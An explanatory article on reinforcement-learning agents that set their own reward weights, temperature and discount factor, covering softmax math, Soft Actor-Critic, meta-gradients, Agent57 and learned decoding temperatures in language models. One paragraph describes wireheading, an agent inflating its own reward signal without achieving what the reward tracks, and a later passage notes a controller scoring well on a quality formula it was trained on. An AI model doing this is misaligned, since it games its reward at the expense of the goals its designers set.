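# Agents that can tune the intensity of their own drives

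## What it means to set the strength of one's own drives

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent may be a program playing a video game or a robot learning to walk, and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how animals and people learn from food, money and pain. A few numbers determine how strongly such an agent pursues anything: how much a reward counts, how randomly the agent acts, how far ahead it looks, and how much weight it gives food relative to novelty. Engineers normally fix these numbers in a machine, and physiology governs their counterparts in an animal, but some agents can adjust the numbers themselves. How they would use this ability depends partly on how each number affects behaviour and partly on the standard used to judge the result.

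### Reward, value and choice

A reward is a number that the agent receives after an action. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. Since an action can pay off late, the agent aims at the return, which adds up the coming rewards and multiplies each by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) calculates that with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. With a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts. The value of an action, written Q(a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then follows its policy.

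A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest value. The trouble with this is that an agent with wrong estimates may never try the actions that would correct them, so many designs add some randomness. A common way to do it is the softmax rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q(a)/T):

p(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(b)/T), with the sum running over all available actions b

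T is the temperature. At T = 1, in Murphy's figures, two actions worth 4 and 6 get probabilities of 12% and 88%, while actions worth 4.9 and 5.1 get 45% and 55%. The agent becomes greedy as T falls towards 0, and the probabilities even out as T rises. Neuroscientists usually write the rule with the inverse temperature, β = 1/T, so a high β means consistent choice.

Softmax choice depends only on the differences between values. If every action's value rises by 10 points, the factor exp(10/T) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, at a fixed temperature, adding the same amount to every action's value is the only change to the values that preserves the probabilities. Multiplying the values therefore generally changes the probabilities.

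### Two drives and one decision

A drive is a standing tendency to pursue one kind of outcome, such as food, novelty or success at a task, and it enters the agent's reward as a weighted term. *Neural Networks with Motivation* (Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with rats, which normally avoid very salty food but seek it out after a salt-free diet. The salt is the same, but the multiplier on its reward has changed from −1 to +1. An animal with several needs has a list of multipliers, one for each need, such as thirst or hunger. The reward it perceives is the sum of each multiplier times what the world supplies for that need.

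Suppose an agent has a drive for food and a drive for novelty. Action A yields 3 units of food and no novelty. Action B yields 1 unit of food and 3 of novelty. With a weight of 1 on food and 0.5 on novelty, A totals 3 and B totals 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The table gives the totals under that setting and three variations.

| Food weight | Novelty weight | Temperature | Total for A | Total for B | Greedy choice | Softmax probability of A |
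|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | A | 62% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | B | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 | A | 73% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | A | 73% |

A greedy agent's choice depends only on the ratio of the two weights, and it chooses B whenever the novelty weight is more than two thirds of the food weight. Raising the novelty weight alone to 1 therefore switches the choice to B, but doubling both weights does not, even though the novelty weight again ends up at 1.

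If every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, an agent that maximises expected return still ranks all its prospects, including gambles, in the same order. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues showed this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). The order stays the same because a return is a sum of rewards, so every return is multiplied by that number too. Such an agent would therefore act no differently if it "wanted everything twice as much".

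Randomness alone does not make the scale of the rewards matter. Under a cruder rule called epsilon-greedy, the agent takes the best action except for a fixed fraction of the time, when it picks at random. In Murphy's comparison, with that fraction at 10% and two actions, the better action has a 95% probability of being chosen whether it leads by 8 points or by a tenth of a point.

### Reward scale and temperature are one dial

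For a softmax agent, overall intensity does affect choices. In the last two rows of the table, doubling both weights and halving the temperature each produce the same 73%. The rule depends only on the quotient Q/T, so an agent that feels every reward twice as strongly makes the same choices as one with half the temperature.

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents a learning algorithm built around this equivalence. The agent maximises reward plus the temperature times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how random the policy is. Dividing this objective by the temperature doesn't change the best policy, so the temperature can be dropped and the scale of the reward used to control randomness instead. The researchers varied the reward scale in a simulated walking task called Ant. With small rewards, the agent acted almost at random and failed to exploit what it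 had found. With large ones, it learned fast at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in poor behaviour because it had stopped exploring. The best scale differed from task to task, and the researchers had to search for it each time.

Other engineers design agents so that exploration does not depend on the arbitrary units of reward. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), divides returns by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. It does this only when the range exceeds 1, because scaling up very small returns would amplify noise. With this normalisation, one fixed weight on randomness worked for more than 150 tasks. If such an agent turned up all its drives by the same factor, the normalisation would undo the change once the range of its returns exceeded 1, but the agent could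 still change the drives' relative strengths.

The equivalence also limits what an observer can learn from an agent's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that softmax choices reveal the scale of the rewards if the observer knows the temperature, whereas greedy choices never do. If the temperature is unknown too, many pairs of reward and temperature fit the same behaviour equally well; *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) characterises the whole class of such pairs. Researchers face this problem when they fit these models to people. *Associability-modulated loss learning is increased in posttraumatic stress disorder* first estimates the inverse temperature in a model without reward sensitivity, then holds it at the group average while estimating the sensitivity. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* fits two separate families of models, one with an inverse temperature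 and the other with reward sensitivity.

Reward sensitivity is the factor by which an agent multiplies a reward before learning from it or acting on it. It is easy to confuse with the learning rate, and Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, set out to pull the two apart. In their model a person holds an expectation Q and corrects it after each trial:

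new Q = Q + ε(ρr − Q)

Here r is the reward, ρ the reward sensitivity and ε the learning rate. Suppose two people start with an expectation of 0. The first has ρ = 2 and ε = 0.1, and the second has ρ = 1 and ε = 0.2. After one reward of 1, both have an expectation of 0.2. But if the reward comes three times in four over many trials, the first person's expectation settles around 1.5 and the second person's around 0.75. Sensitivity determines where the expectation settles and the learning rate determines how quickly it gets there, so the learning rate does not count as a motivational setting, although an agent might well control it.

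Huys and colleagues fitted the model to 392 sessions of a task in which correct answers to one of two pictures were rewarded more often. People with higher scores for anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure, had lower reward sensitivity, but anhedonia was not linked to learning rate. Comparisons between whole groups, such as depressed patients and controls, gave weaker evidence, because letting either parameter differ between groups did not clearly improve the fit.

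The model's choice rule has no separate temperature, so low sensitivity to reward (ρ) could just reflect noisy choice. A drive's strength is much easier to measure relative to another drive, and the model's second term, for the pull of the task instructions, helps distinguish the two explanations. A general increase in randomness would shrink both terms, while a fall in ρ alone means that the pull of reward has weakened relative to the pull of the instructions.

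### The level that acts and the level that sets

All these cases involve a base level that acts in the world under given motivational settings and a meta level that chooses those settings. In the Ant experiments, the base level was the program and the meta level was a group of researchers who tried one reward scale after another. An agent that tunes its own drives contains both levels.

Such a meta level can adjust four kinds of setting: reward sensitivity and temperature, both introduced above, the discount factor, and the weights of the individual drives. The discount factor determines how much the future counts and, like a drive's weight, can reverse a greedy choice. For example, a reward of 2 that is ten steps away is worth 1.81 at a discount factor of 0.99, which is more than an immediate reward of 1, but only 0.70 at a discount factor of 0.9.

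Some of those drives concern things in the world, such as food. Others run on intrinsic reward, which the agent generates internally. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) write in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* that intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own history and its model of the world, so curiosity can arise anywhere, whereas a reward for food arises only where there is food. In practice, curiosity is often a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried.

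Their survey of 52 papers includes several working meta levels, most of them simple. Schweighofer and Doya made small random changes to an agent's exploration setting and kept those that improved performance. Sequeira and colleagues searched for the weights on a set of internal reward terms that best served the agent's overall goal. Across the survey, agents with emotion-like adjustments often earned more reward or learned faster than agents without them. But nearly every team designed its own test, so the results are hard to compare.

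### Three judges of a change

"Improved performance" needs a measure, which could be the agent's preferences before the change, its preferences afterwards, or an outside score that it cannot alter. The agent with the food and novelty drives shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose its meta level raises the novelty weight from 0.5 to 1, and the agent, being greedy, switches from A to B.

The change lowers the agent's score from 3 to 2.5 under the old weights but raises it from 3 to 4 under the new ones. An outside score that counts units of food falls from 3 to 1, while one that counts units of novelty rises from 0 to 3. We therefore can't say how an agent should adjust its drives until we specify which score to use.

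Judging a change of weights by the agent's old preferences or by its new ones is also biased, in opposite directions. Suppose the weights affect only the agent's own choices. A greedy agent with correct estimates already takes the action that is best by its old weights, so any change that matters is for the worse by those weights. After any change, it takes the action that is best by its new weights, so every change is acceptable by the new weights. Judging a proposed change by the agent's existing preferences is called current-preference evaluation, and its bias against change is the intuition behind a theorem on when agents preserve their drives.

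A softmax agent is different, because it sometimes takes the option it values less. In the first row of the table it takes A 62% of the time, for an expected total of 2.81 by the original weights. If it doubles both weights, it takes A 73% of the time and the expected total, still by the original weights, rises to 2.87, so the change is better by the agent's original preferences. This is an instance of a general result that an agent free to set its own temperature lowers it. The calculation assumes that the agent's estimates are right, and the agents that got stuck in the Ant task could not rely on that.

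None of the three judges compares the old total on the old scale with the new total on the new scale. When the greedy agent doubles its weights, its total goes from 3 to 6, though it does the same thing and gets the same food. A meta level that tried to maximise this total would keep doubling the weights forever. Raising one's own reward signal without producing more of what it was meant to track is called wireheading.

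An agent can also raise the reward it perceives without direct access to its weights. Shuvaev and colleagues placed a simulated agent in a building with four rooms, which supply water, food, sleep and work. The weight on each resource falls to zero when the agent consumes it, then rises by one per step up to a cap. An agent that moves back and forth between two adjacent rooms perceives an average reward of 1 per step. An agent that tours all four rooms lets each appetite build for nine steps before satisfying it, and averages 3.3 if the cap is high enough. If the cap is 1, the tour averages only 0.67, so moving between two rooms is better. The researchers' trained networks learned to tour all four rooms when the cap was high and to stay with two when it was low. They had no control over the rule that changes their weights, but they learned to plan around it. Both routes supply one unit of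 a resource at every step, so the agent consumes the same total amount on either one.

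## Agents that set how randomly they act

A softmax agent making a single choice never loses expected value by acting less randomly, provided its value estimates are correct. Yet engineered systems that set their own temperature keep some randomness, partly because it is useful and partly because their designers do not let them remove it.

### Why less randomness raises expected value

Take one choice among actions with known values Q(a). In terms of the inverse temperature β, the softmax rule is p(a) = exp(βQ(a))/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expected value is V = Σ p(a)Q(a). A small increase in β changes each probability at the rate

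dp(a)/dβ = p(a)(Q(a) − V)

Actions worth more than the average therefore gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying each rate by Q(a) and adding them up gives

dV/dβ = Σ p(a)Q(a)² − V²

The right-hand side is the variance of the values under the current policy. A variance is never negative, so V cannot fall as β rises, and V rises when the available actions differ in value. *A Predictive Theory of Games* and *The geometry of moral decision making* (2025) both contain this result. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses a similar derivation to prove that the entropy of the choice never falls as the temperature rises.

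With two options worth 3 and 2, the numbers are as follows.

| β | Probability of the better option | Expected value | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.73 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 2.88 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.98 | 0.02 |

Each further reduction in temperature raises expected value by less, but still raises it. An agent that could freely set its temperature and cared only about expected value would therefore keep lowering it towards zero. Changing the temperature, unlike changing the weight on a drive, doesn't alter what the agent values, so the agent would judge the change the same way before and after making it.

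### Reasons to keep some

The derivation assumes that the agent knows the values, that they do not depend on its policy, and that choosing precisely costs nothing.

Suppose the first option is always worth 3, while the second is equally likely to be worth 4 or 0, for an average of 2. One try reveals which. An agent that takes the first option in all ten rounds collects 30. If it tries the second option once and then sticks with whichever is better, it expects 2 from the first round and 3.5 from each of the other nine, for a total of 33.5. A greedy agent never tries the second option. A softmax agent has a 27% chance of trying it in each round at β = 1, but only a 2% chance at β = 4.

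Raising the temperature is a crude way to explore, however, because it makes an agent more random without directing it toward what it doesn't know. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods for language models, calls temperature sampling the most basic form of exploration and notes that it does not systematically encourage deep exploration. An agent that randomizes each step independently is unlikely to make a discovery that takes ten unusual steps in a row.

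Another reason to act randomly is that an opponent can exploit predictable behavior. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. An opponent who notices that a player always shows heads wins every round. If the player instead chooses each side at random half the time, they break even on average whatever the opponent does. The derivation does not apply here because the value of showing heads depends on how predictable the player is. The game's payoffs determine the right mixture, and a softmax over the player's current values may not produce it.

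Precision may also be expensive. An antelope that compared every escape route before running would probably be eaten first, as Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, point out. They start from a default policy p₀, which the agent follows if it does no thinking, and charge it for moving away from the default:

net value = Σ p(a)Q(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p₀(a))

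The logarithm follows from three postulates: the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on probabilities, the costs of successive steps add up, and less probable outcomes have higher costs. The policy with the highest net value makes p(a) proportional to p₀(a)exp(βQ(a)), which is the softmax rule when the default treats all actions alike. As β falls to zero, the agent follows its default, and as β grows without limit, it becomes perfectly rational.

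In the example with values 3 and 2, suppose the default is a coin flip and each unit of information (measured with natural logarithms) subtracts 1 from the value. The coin flip uses no information, so its net value is 2.50. Choosing the better option 73% of the time takes 0.11 units, for a net value of 2.62. Choosing it 88% of the time takes 0.33 units and leaves 2.55, and always choosing it takes 0.69 and leaves 2.31. The best policy is the 73% one, which is softmax at β = 1.

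On this account, 1/β is the utility the agent loses per unit of information it processes, and the agent can't simply choose it. If it acted as though β were 4 without reducing that loss, the extra precision would lose it more utility than it gained. But softmax behaviour doesn't show that an agent faces such a loss. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the same rule, including the entropy term, from axioms that don't involve computation. One axiom requires that a better action always gets a higher probability than a worse one. Greedy choice violates this because it gives every action that isn't the best a probability of zero.

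### Soft Actor-Critic holds randomness at a target

Soft Actor-Critic, the algorithm from the Ant task, maximises reward plus temperature times entropy. Letting an agent pick the temperature that makes this sum largest would be a mistake, because the agent would be setting the rate of its own bonus for acting randomly and would raise it forever. With options worth 3 and 2, raising the temperature from 1 to 4 increases the sum at the best policy from 3.31 to 5.30, although the expected reward falls from 2.73 to 2.56.

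Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, automated the setting in a different way. The designer chooses a target entropy, and the agent maximises reward alone, provided that its entropy, averaged over the situations it meets, is at least the target. The temperature then follows a rule like a thermostat's:

new temperature = temperature − step size × (current entropy − target entropy)

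The temperature falls when the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random. Only the average randomness has to meet the target, so the agent can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and explore where the best action is uncertain. Haarnoja and colleagues saw no need for an upper limit on entropy. The policy with the highest return is deterministic when the agent can observe everything relevant, so they expected reward to push entropy down to the target anyway.

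In simulated control tasks, the automatic rule worked well without separate tuning for each task. It also let a four-legged robot learn to walk on flat ground in about two hours, and the robot then handled slopes, steps and wooden blocks that it had not encountered in training. In the simulated tasks, the agent acted randomly only while learning and took its average action when tested.

A designer can still choose a bad target. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021) examines tasks with a fixed list of actions, such as button presses. In most of them, no good policy is as random as the usual target requires, so the temperature rises until the agent acts almost at random. The paper's remedy is to lower the target gradually during training. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (November 2026) still combines a learned temperature with a falling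 target. In all these versions, the agent adjusts its temperature to meet a level of randomness that people set.

### A language model that learns its own temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and samples from the softmax of those scores. The logits take the place of the values Q(a), but they rank continuations only by how likely they are, so the most probable text may not be the best or lead to a correct answer.

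Randomness matters more when a model gets many attempts, because a deterministic model would make the same mistake each time. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) measures the share of 120 competition problems that a trained model solves at least once in 256 attempts. The share was 58.25% at a temperature of 0.4, 61.40% at 0.6 and 59.10% at 0.8.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, replaced the fixed temperature with one that the model learns to set as it writes. Their system, IntroLLM, adds a small network, or head, that reads the model's hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits. The head adds about 0.12% to the size of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. For every token, the process runs as follows:

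1. The model computes its hidden state from the problem and the text so far.
2. The head turns the hidden state into three numbers.
3. The first number sets the probability of changing the temperature. A random draw decides, and if the answer is no, the previous temperature stays.
4. If the answer is yes, the other two numbers define a probability distribution between 0 and 1. The head draws from it and maps the result onto the range from 0.6 to 1.5.
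5. The model divides its logits by the temperature and draws the next token.

The model writes eight answers to each training problem. A program scores each answer 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise, then normalizes each score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Training first adjusts the token policy while holding the recorded temperatures fixed, then adjusts the head while holding the recorded tokens fixed. Both updates use the normalized score. They alternate because updating both parts at once could make training unstable, as each would be adapting to the other while the other changed.

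Zhou and colleagues trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on six other problem sets. With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, IntroLLM averaged 40.91% correct. The best fixed temperature, 1.2, reached 39.60%, and a preset schedule that lowers the temperature as the model writes reached 39.66%. The method in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026), which learns to choose one temperature for a whole answer, reached 38.83%. IntroLLM's lead was larger when a problem counted as solved if at least one of eight attempts was correct. On the three sets scored this way, it averaged 73.50%, and the best alternative averaged 69.21%.

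IntroLLM lost some comparisons. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a fixed temperature of 1.2 scored 68.35% on the MATH-500 problem set, against IntroLLM's 67.53%. With the larger model, the preset schedule narrowly beat it on another set, 23.90% to 23.48%. IntroLLM's biggest lead, 19.17% to 15.00% on the 2024 AIME competition, amounts to 46 correct answers instead of 36, from eight attempts at each of 30 problems. Its answers also became 30–40% longer than the fixed-temperature baseline's. Zhou and colleagues interpret the extra length as deeper reasoning, but the longer answers make it harder to tell how much of the gain comes from better-placed randomness.

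The head learned to use higher temperatures on harder problems and at words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower ones during calculation. It could not have removed all randomness, because the designers set a minimum temperature of 0.6. The comparison model became more deterministic even though its temperature was fixed. Ordinary training quickly lowered its entropy by widening the gaps between logits, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

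### Other learned controllers

Other researchers freeze the language model and train only the part that controls its randomness. *The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoDeco, which predicts a temperature and a cutoff that excludes improbable tokens. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes two adapters, one that picks a sampling strategy for each prompt and one that picks a temperature for each token. *Test-Time Adaptive Decoding Policy via Learning for Self-Improving Generation* (Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to summaries. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (Kong and Lin, 2026) presents Scenario-Actor, which chooses one temperature based on the social setting a prompt suggests.

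| System | What it observes | How it learns | Result against a fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDeco | Hidden state at each token | Imitates sampled solutions to mathematics problems | 46.05% against 42.59% on mathematics, with an 8-billion-parameter model |
| Prompt-level adapter | Prompt and number of attempts allowed | Reward for correct answers | 74.20% against 72.10% on MATH |
| Token-level adapter | Hidden state and number of tokens left | Reward for correct answers | 82.33% against 72.10% on MATH |
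| Summary controller | Hidden states, top logits, entropy and length so far | Reward from a formula for summary quality | 0.353 against 0.275 on scientific articles |
| Scenario-Actor | Hidden states in the middle of the model | Learns to recognise settings; people assign the temperatures | 0.80 against 0.78 on social goals; 65% against 77% on school mathematics |

AutoDeco learns without reward. Its training adjusts the temperature and the cutoff to make each token of a recorded solution more probable. When the model's first guess is already the recorded token, the best temperature by this measure is near zero, so Wang and colleagues ignored a large share of these tokens to keep AutoDeco from learning to set the temperature too low. AutoDeco scored within one point of the best fixed settings they found by tuning on the test questions themselves, but on a stronger model with 30 billion parameters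 it gained only half a point over the default. After some extra training, AutoDeco also followed requests in plain language. A request for low diversity lowered its average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61, but a request for no randomness produced only a modest drop.

The token-level adapter's ten-point gain over greedy choice, the best fixed strategy in that test, is the largest in the table. Su and colleagues found that the trained policy mostly used the best fixed strategy and departed from it selectively. A version given only the entropy of the next token scored about 72%, no better than the fixed strategies, so the adapter was doing more than adding randomness where the next token was uncertain. Su and colleagues could not find a simple rule that explained the adapter's choices.

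Scenario-Actor has no reward to correct the temperatures it sets, and it can set them badly. It classified only 5% of the school mathematics problems as rigorous, the category with the lowest temperature, and used temperatures of 0.82 to 0.88 where greedy choice worked best. Its small lead on social goals over a fixed temperature of 0.7 was not statistically significant, although it did clearly better on open-ended instructions.

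### Why the temperature alone offers no way to cheat

The temperature that IntroLLM and the two adapters set is not part of their reward, which depends only on whether the finished answer passes an outside check. Changing the temperature changes which texts the model is likely to write, and raises the reward only if more of them pass. If the checker accepted some wrong answers, a more random model might find them sooner, but that would be a flaw in the checker.

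A summary can score higher on a quality formula without being one that readers would prefer, even if the controller that sets the temperature has no access to the formula. Bhardwaj and colleagues used a formula that gives half its weight to overlap with a reference summary and also takes account of length, repetition and closing punctuation. When they trained a controller on overlap alone, it scored 0.169, while a fixed temperature of 0.3 scored 0.170. Much of the gain under the full formula may therefore come from the other terms, and the researchers measured that gain with the same formula they used to train the controller.

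### Does immediate reward undervalue exploration?

In the ten-round example, trying the uncertain option lowers the reward by 1 on average in the first round and raises it only later, so a meta level that counted only the current round would never allow the trial. Similarly, if a risky attempt turns up a method that helps the model with many later problems, IntroLLM's head gets credit only for that attempt's own answer. By this argument, the head should settle on less randomness than is best for training as a whole.

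The results only partly fit. During training, the head raised the temperature, lowered it, then raised it again near the end. The model's entropy stayed well above that of the fixed-temperature baseline early in training. The late rise in temperature doesn't necessarily mean the model became more random, because a model whose logits have spread apart needs a higher temperature to stay equally random.

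The scoring rule also gives extra weight to rare successes. If only one answer in a group of eight is correct, its scaled score is 2.65; if seven are correct, each gets 0.38. A rare success on a hard problem thus counts seven times as much as a routine success on an easy one. This can offset some of the bias against exploration, but the rule still doesn't reward what the model learns from a failed attempt. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their head with one that earned reward for the model's later progress, so the size of any shortfall is unknown.

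*TGRL* (2026) measures the value of exploration more directly. For each problem, the model generates one group of answers at a low temperature and another at a high temperature, and the difference in reward between the groups estimates what the extra randomness gained. Training then assigns this gain to the tokens whose probabilities depend most on the temperature. The method worked on mathematics, programming and a household-task simulation, and tests with parts of it removed indicated that sampling more randomly would not have been enough on its own. The estimate still comes from the rewards of the current attempts, so it too leaves out what a failed attempt contributes to later learning.

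## Agents that learn the weights of their own rewards

An agent that evaluates a change to its drives will get a biased result whether it uses its old reward weights or its new ones. Researchers who build agents that adjust their own rewards therefore mostly use an outside score, such as points in a video game, to decide which weights are best.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, take evolution as their model. Natural selection favours animals that leave many descendants, but the animals themselves want food, sex and play, and learn during their lives how to get them. The formal version has an agent, a set R of reward functions that it could learn from, and a range of environments. A fitness function F scores the agent's whole life history, h. The best reward function is

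r* = the r in R with the highest average F(h)

where the average covers the histories that result when the agent learns from r in different environments. The agent learns only from r, and F plays no part in its decisions. R includes a reward that pays directly for fitness, so r* can never do worse than that one.

It can do much better, as one of their simulations shows. The agent lives for 10,000 steps on a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the agent can detect it only from the same square. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten. The agent learns a model of its world by counting what has followed each action, then acts greedily on the best plan according to that model. Its reward has two terms:

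reward = food weight × (1 after eating, otherwise 0) + novelty weight × (1 − 1/c)

Here, c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. Singh and colleagues compared weights over 200 simulated lifetimes.

| Reward | Food weight | Novelty weight | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
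| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent that valued only food ate about one worm in its life. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, and the agent got stuck. With a large novelty weight, the agent kept moving through the corridors, even though its model was just as bad. Because the agent is greedy, the researchers needed to search only over the ratio and signs of the weights.

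### Why only a limited agent gains

If an agent could always find the behaviour with the highest expected fitness, given what it can observe, no reward could improve on fitness itself. A limited agent may never find that behaviour by pursuing fitness directly, so a different reward can bring it closer.

The agent in the worm simulation is limited by its memory. It plans as though its current observation contained everything relevant, so it can't account for having just checked a corridor. An agent that remembered could plan a sensible search from the food reward alone, and a heavy novelty weight might waste its time. The best weights therefore depend on the agent's abilities as well as its environment.

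A short life can also limit an agent. In another of the simulations, food is hidden in two boxes, and the agent must open a box and eat on the next step. With enough time, an agent rewarded only for eating would learn the best routine, but within its actual lifetime it did better with some reward for opening boxes too. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by Samuelson and Swinkels about human desires. Under that argument, someone who fully understood the world would do best by wanting only as many descendants as possible, but creatures that know less leave more descendants if they desire food and sex.

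### Differentiating through the learning update

For the box simulation, Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each over many simulated lifetimes. An agent with one life needs a cheaper method. Meta-gradient reinforcement learning calculates how a small change in a setting would have altered what the agent just learned, and whether that would have helped. With θ for the parameters of the policy and η for the adjustable settings, it works as follows:

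1. The agent acts and records its experience.
2. It updates its policy by a learning rule f that depends on the settings: θ′ = θ + f(experience, θ, η).
3. It measures the new policy on further experience, using an outer objective J′ whose own settings stay fixed.
4. It calculates how J′ depends on η through the update: dJ′/dη = (dJ′/dθ′) × (dθ′/dη).
5. It moves η a little in the direction that raises J′, and starts again.

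In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in ten steps, which is worth 0.70 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 1.81 at 0.99. The agent has one parameter x, which starts at 0, and it waits with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)). With a discount factor of 0.9, a learning update with a step size of 1 moves x to x′ = −0.076 and makes waiting less likely. If the outer objective J′ uses 0.99, J′ increases with x′ at a rate of 0.20, and x′ increases with the agent's discount factor at a rate of 1.94. The product, 0.39, is positive, so the agent raises its discount factor. Once this passes 0.933, the agent starts learning to wait. The gradient stays positive even beyond 0.99 because a higher discount factor makes the agent learn to wait faster, so the best discount factor for learning can differ from the one in the outer objective.

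*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) applied the method to the discount factor on 57 Atari games. The table gives median scores, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human reference player. Each game started from a position taken from human play.

| Discount factor, fixed or in the outer objective | Agent with that fixed discount factor | Agent that learns its discount factor |
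|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 144.4% | 233.2% |
| 0.995 | 211.9% | 267.9% |

Tuning the fixed discount factor by hand raised the score by 67 points, and learning it raised the score by another 56. When games began with a random number of idle moves, as is more usual, learning the factor added only 18 points to the hand-tuned agent's score.

The outer objective needs its own fixed discount factor because the agent could otherwise increase its return without playing better. In a game with only positive rewards, for example, raising the discount factor makes every return larger.

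### Learning a whole reward function

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, let η stand for the parameters of a network that produces an intrinsic reward between −1 and 1 for each action in each situation. The policy learns from the task reward plus a weighted intrinsic reward. The intrinsic reward network learns from the task reward alone:

change in policy: θ′ = θ + α × gradient of (task return + weighted intrinsic return)

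change in intrinsic reward: η′ = η + b × (gradient of task return with respect to θ′) × (dθ′/dη)

Here α and b are step sizes. Raising the intrinsic reward for an action makes the policy choose that action more often. The method raises this intrinsic reward when choosing the action more often would have earned more task reward, and lowers it when doing so would have earned less.

The learned reward improved results on all 15 Atari games tested, by more than ten percent on nine of them. However, Zheng and colleagues reported the best of several combinations of settings for their method and left the baseline at its default settings, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is. They also tested five simulated robots that received their task reward only once every 20 steps. The learned intrinsic reward improved the performance of four of them but worsened that of the four-legged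 Ant.

In a further test on the robots, the policy received only the intrinsic reward. Compared with receiving both rewards, it did about as well on three robots, worse on one and better on another. An agent can therefore learn a task without a direct drive to succeed at it, as long as task success shapes its other drives.

### Agent57 picks from a menu

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gives an agent 32 pairs of settings, each combining a curiosity weight, which multiplies a reward for novelty, with a discount factor between 0.99 and 0.9999. It treats the choice among them as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts. Before each game, the bandit algorithm picks a pair for the agent to use for the whole game. It judges each pair by the final game score, without discounting or adding the novelty reward. The algorithm considers only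 recent games, because the best pair changes as the agent learns, and favours pairs that have scored well or that it has rarely tried.

This method doesn't require differentiation, so it works for settings that have no smooth effect on learning. A single system learns the behaviour for all 32 pairs at once and can switch between them immediately. However, the agent can only choose from the list.

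Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human reference score on all 57 Atari games. It passed that score on 51 games within 5 billion frames and on the last, Skiing, after 78 billion. Skiing penalises missed gates only at the end of the run, so an agent needs a very high discount factor to learn it. An earlier agent, R2D2, also beat the human score on Skiing with a fixed discount factor of 0.9999, but that setting made it unstable across the other games. Agent57's bandit could choose a high discount factor just for the games where it helped.

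The settings Agent57 chose varied by game. In Hero, a high curiosity weight and a low discount factor worked best throughout. In Gravitar and several others, Agent57 started the same way but later lowered the curiosity weight and raised the discount factor.

Agent57 also combined several other improvements. Adding the bandit alone to a version of R2D2 raised the number of games above human level from 52 to 54. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents MEME, a successor that needs much less play. It reports that MEME scored about 862,000 on Asterix after 200 million frames, compared with Agent57's 763,000 after 90 billion. On Alien, after the same numbers of frames, MEME scored only 41,000, compared with Agent57's 253,000.

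### Learned update rules

Researchers have since extended the outer search from a few settings to the learning rule itself. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) set out to discover a complete update rule from data. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind followed this work with DiscoRL, which replaces the usual hand-written equations with a neural network called a meta-network. Many agents play different games at once, and the meta-network determines how each changes its policy in response to its rewards and predictions. A meta-gradient then adjusts the meta-network so that the agents perform better.

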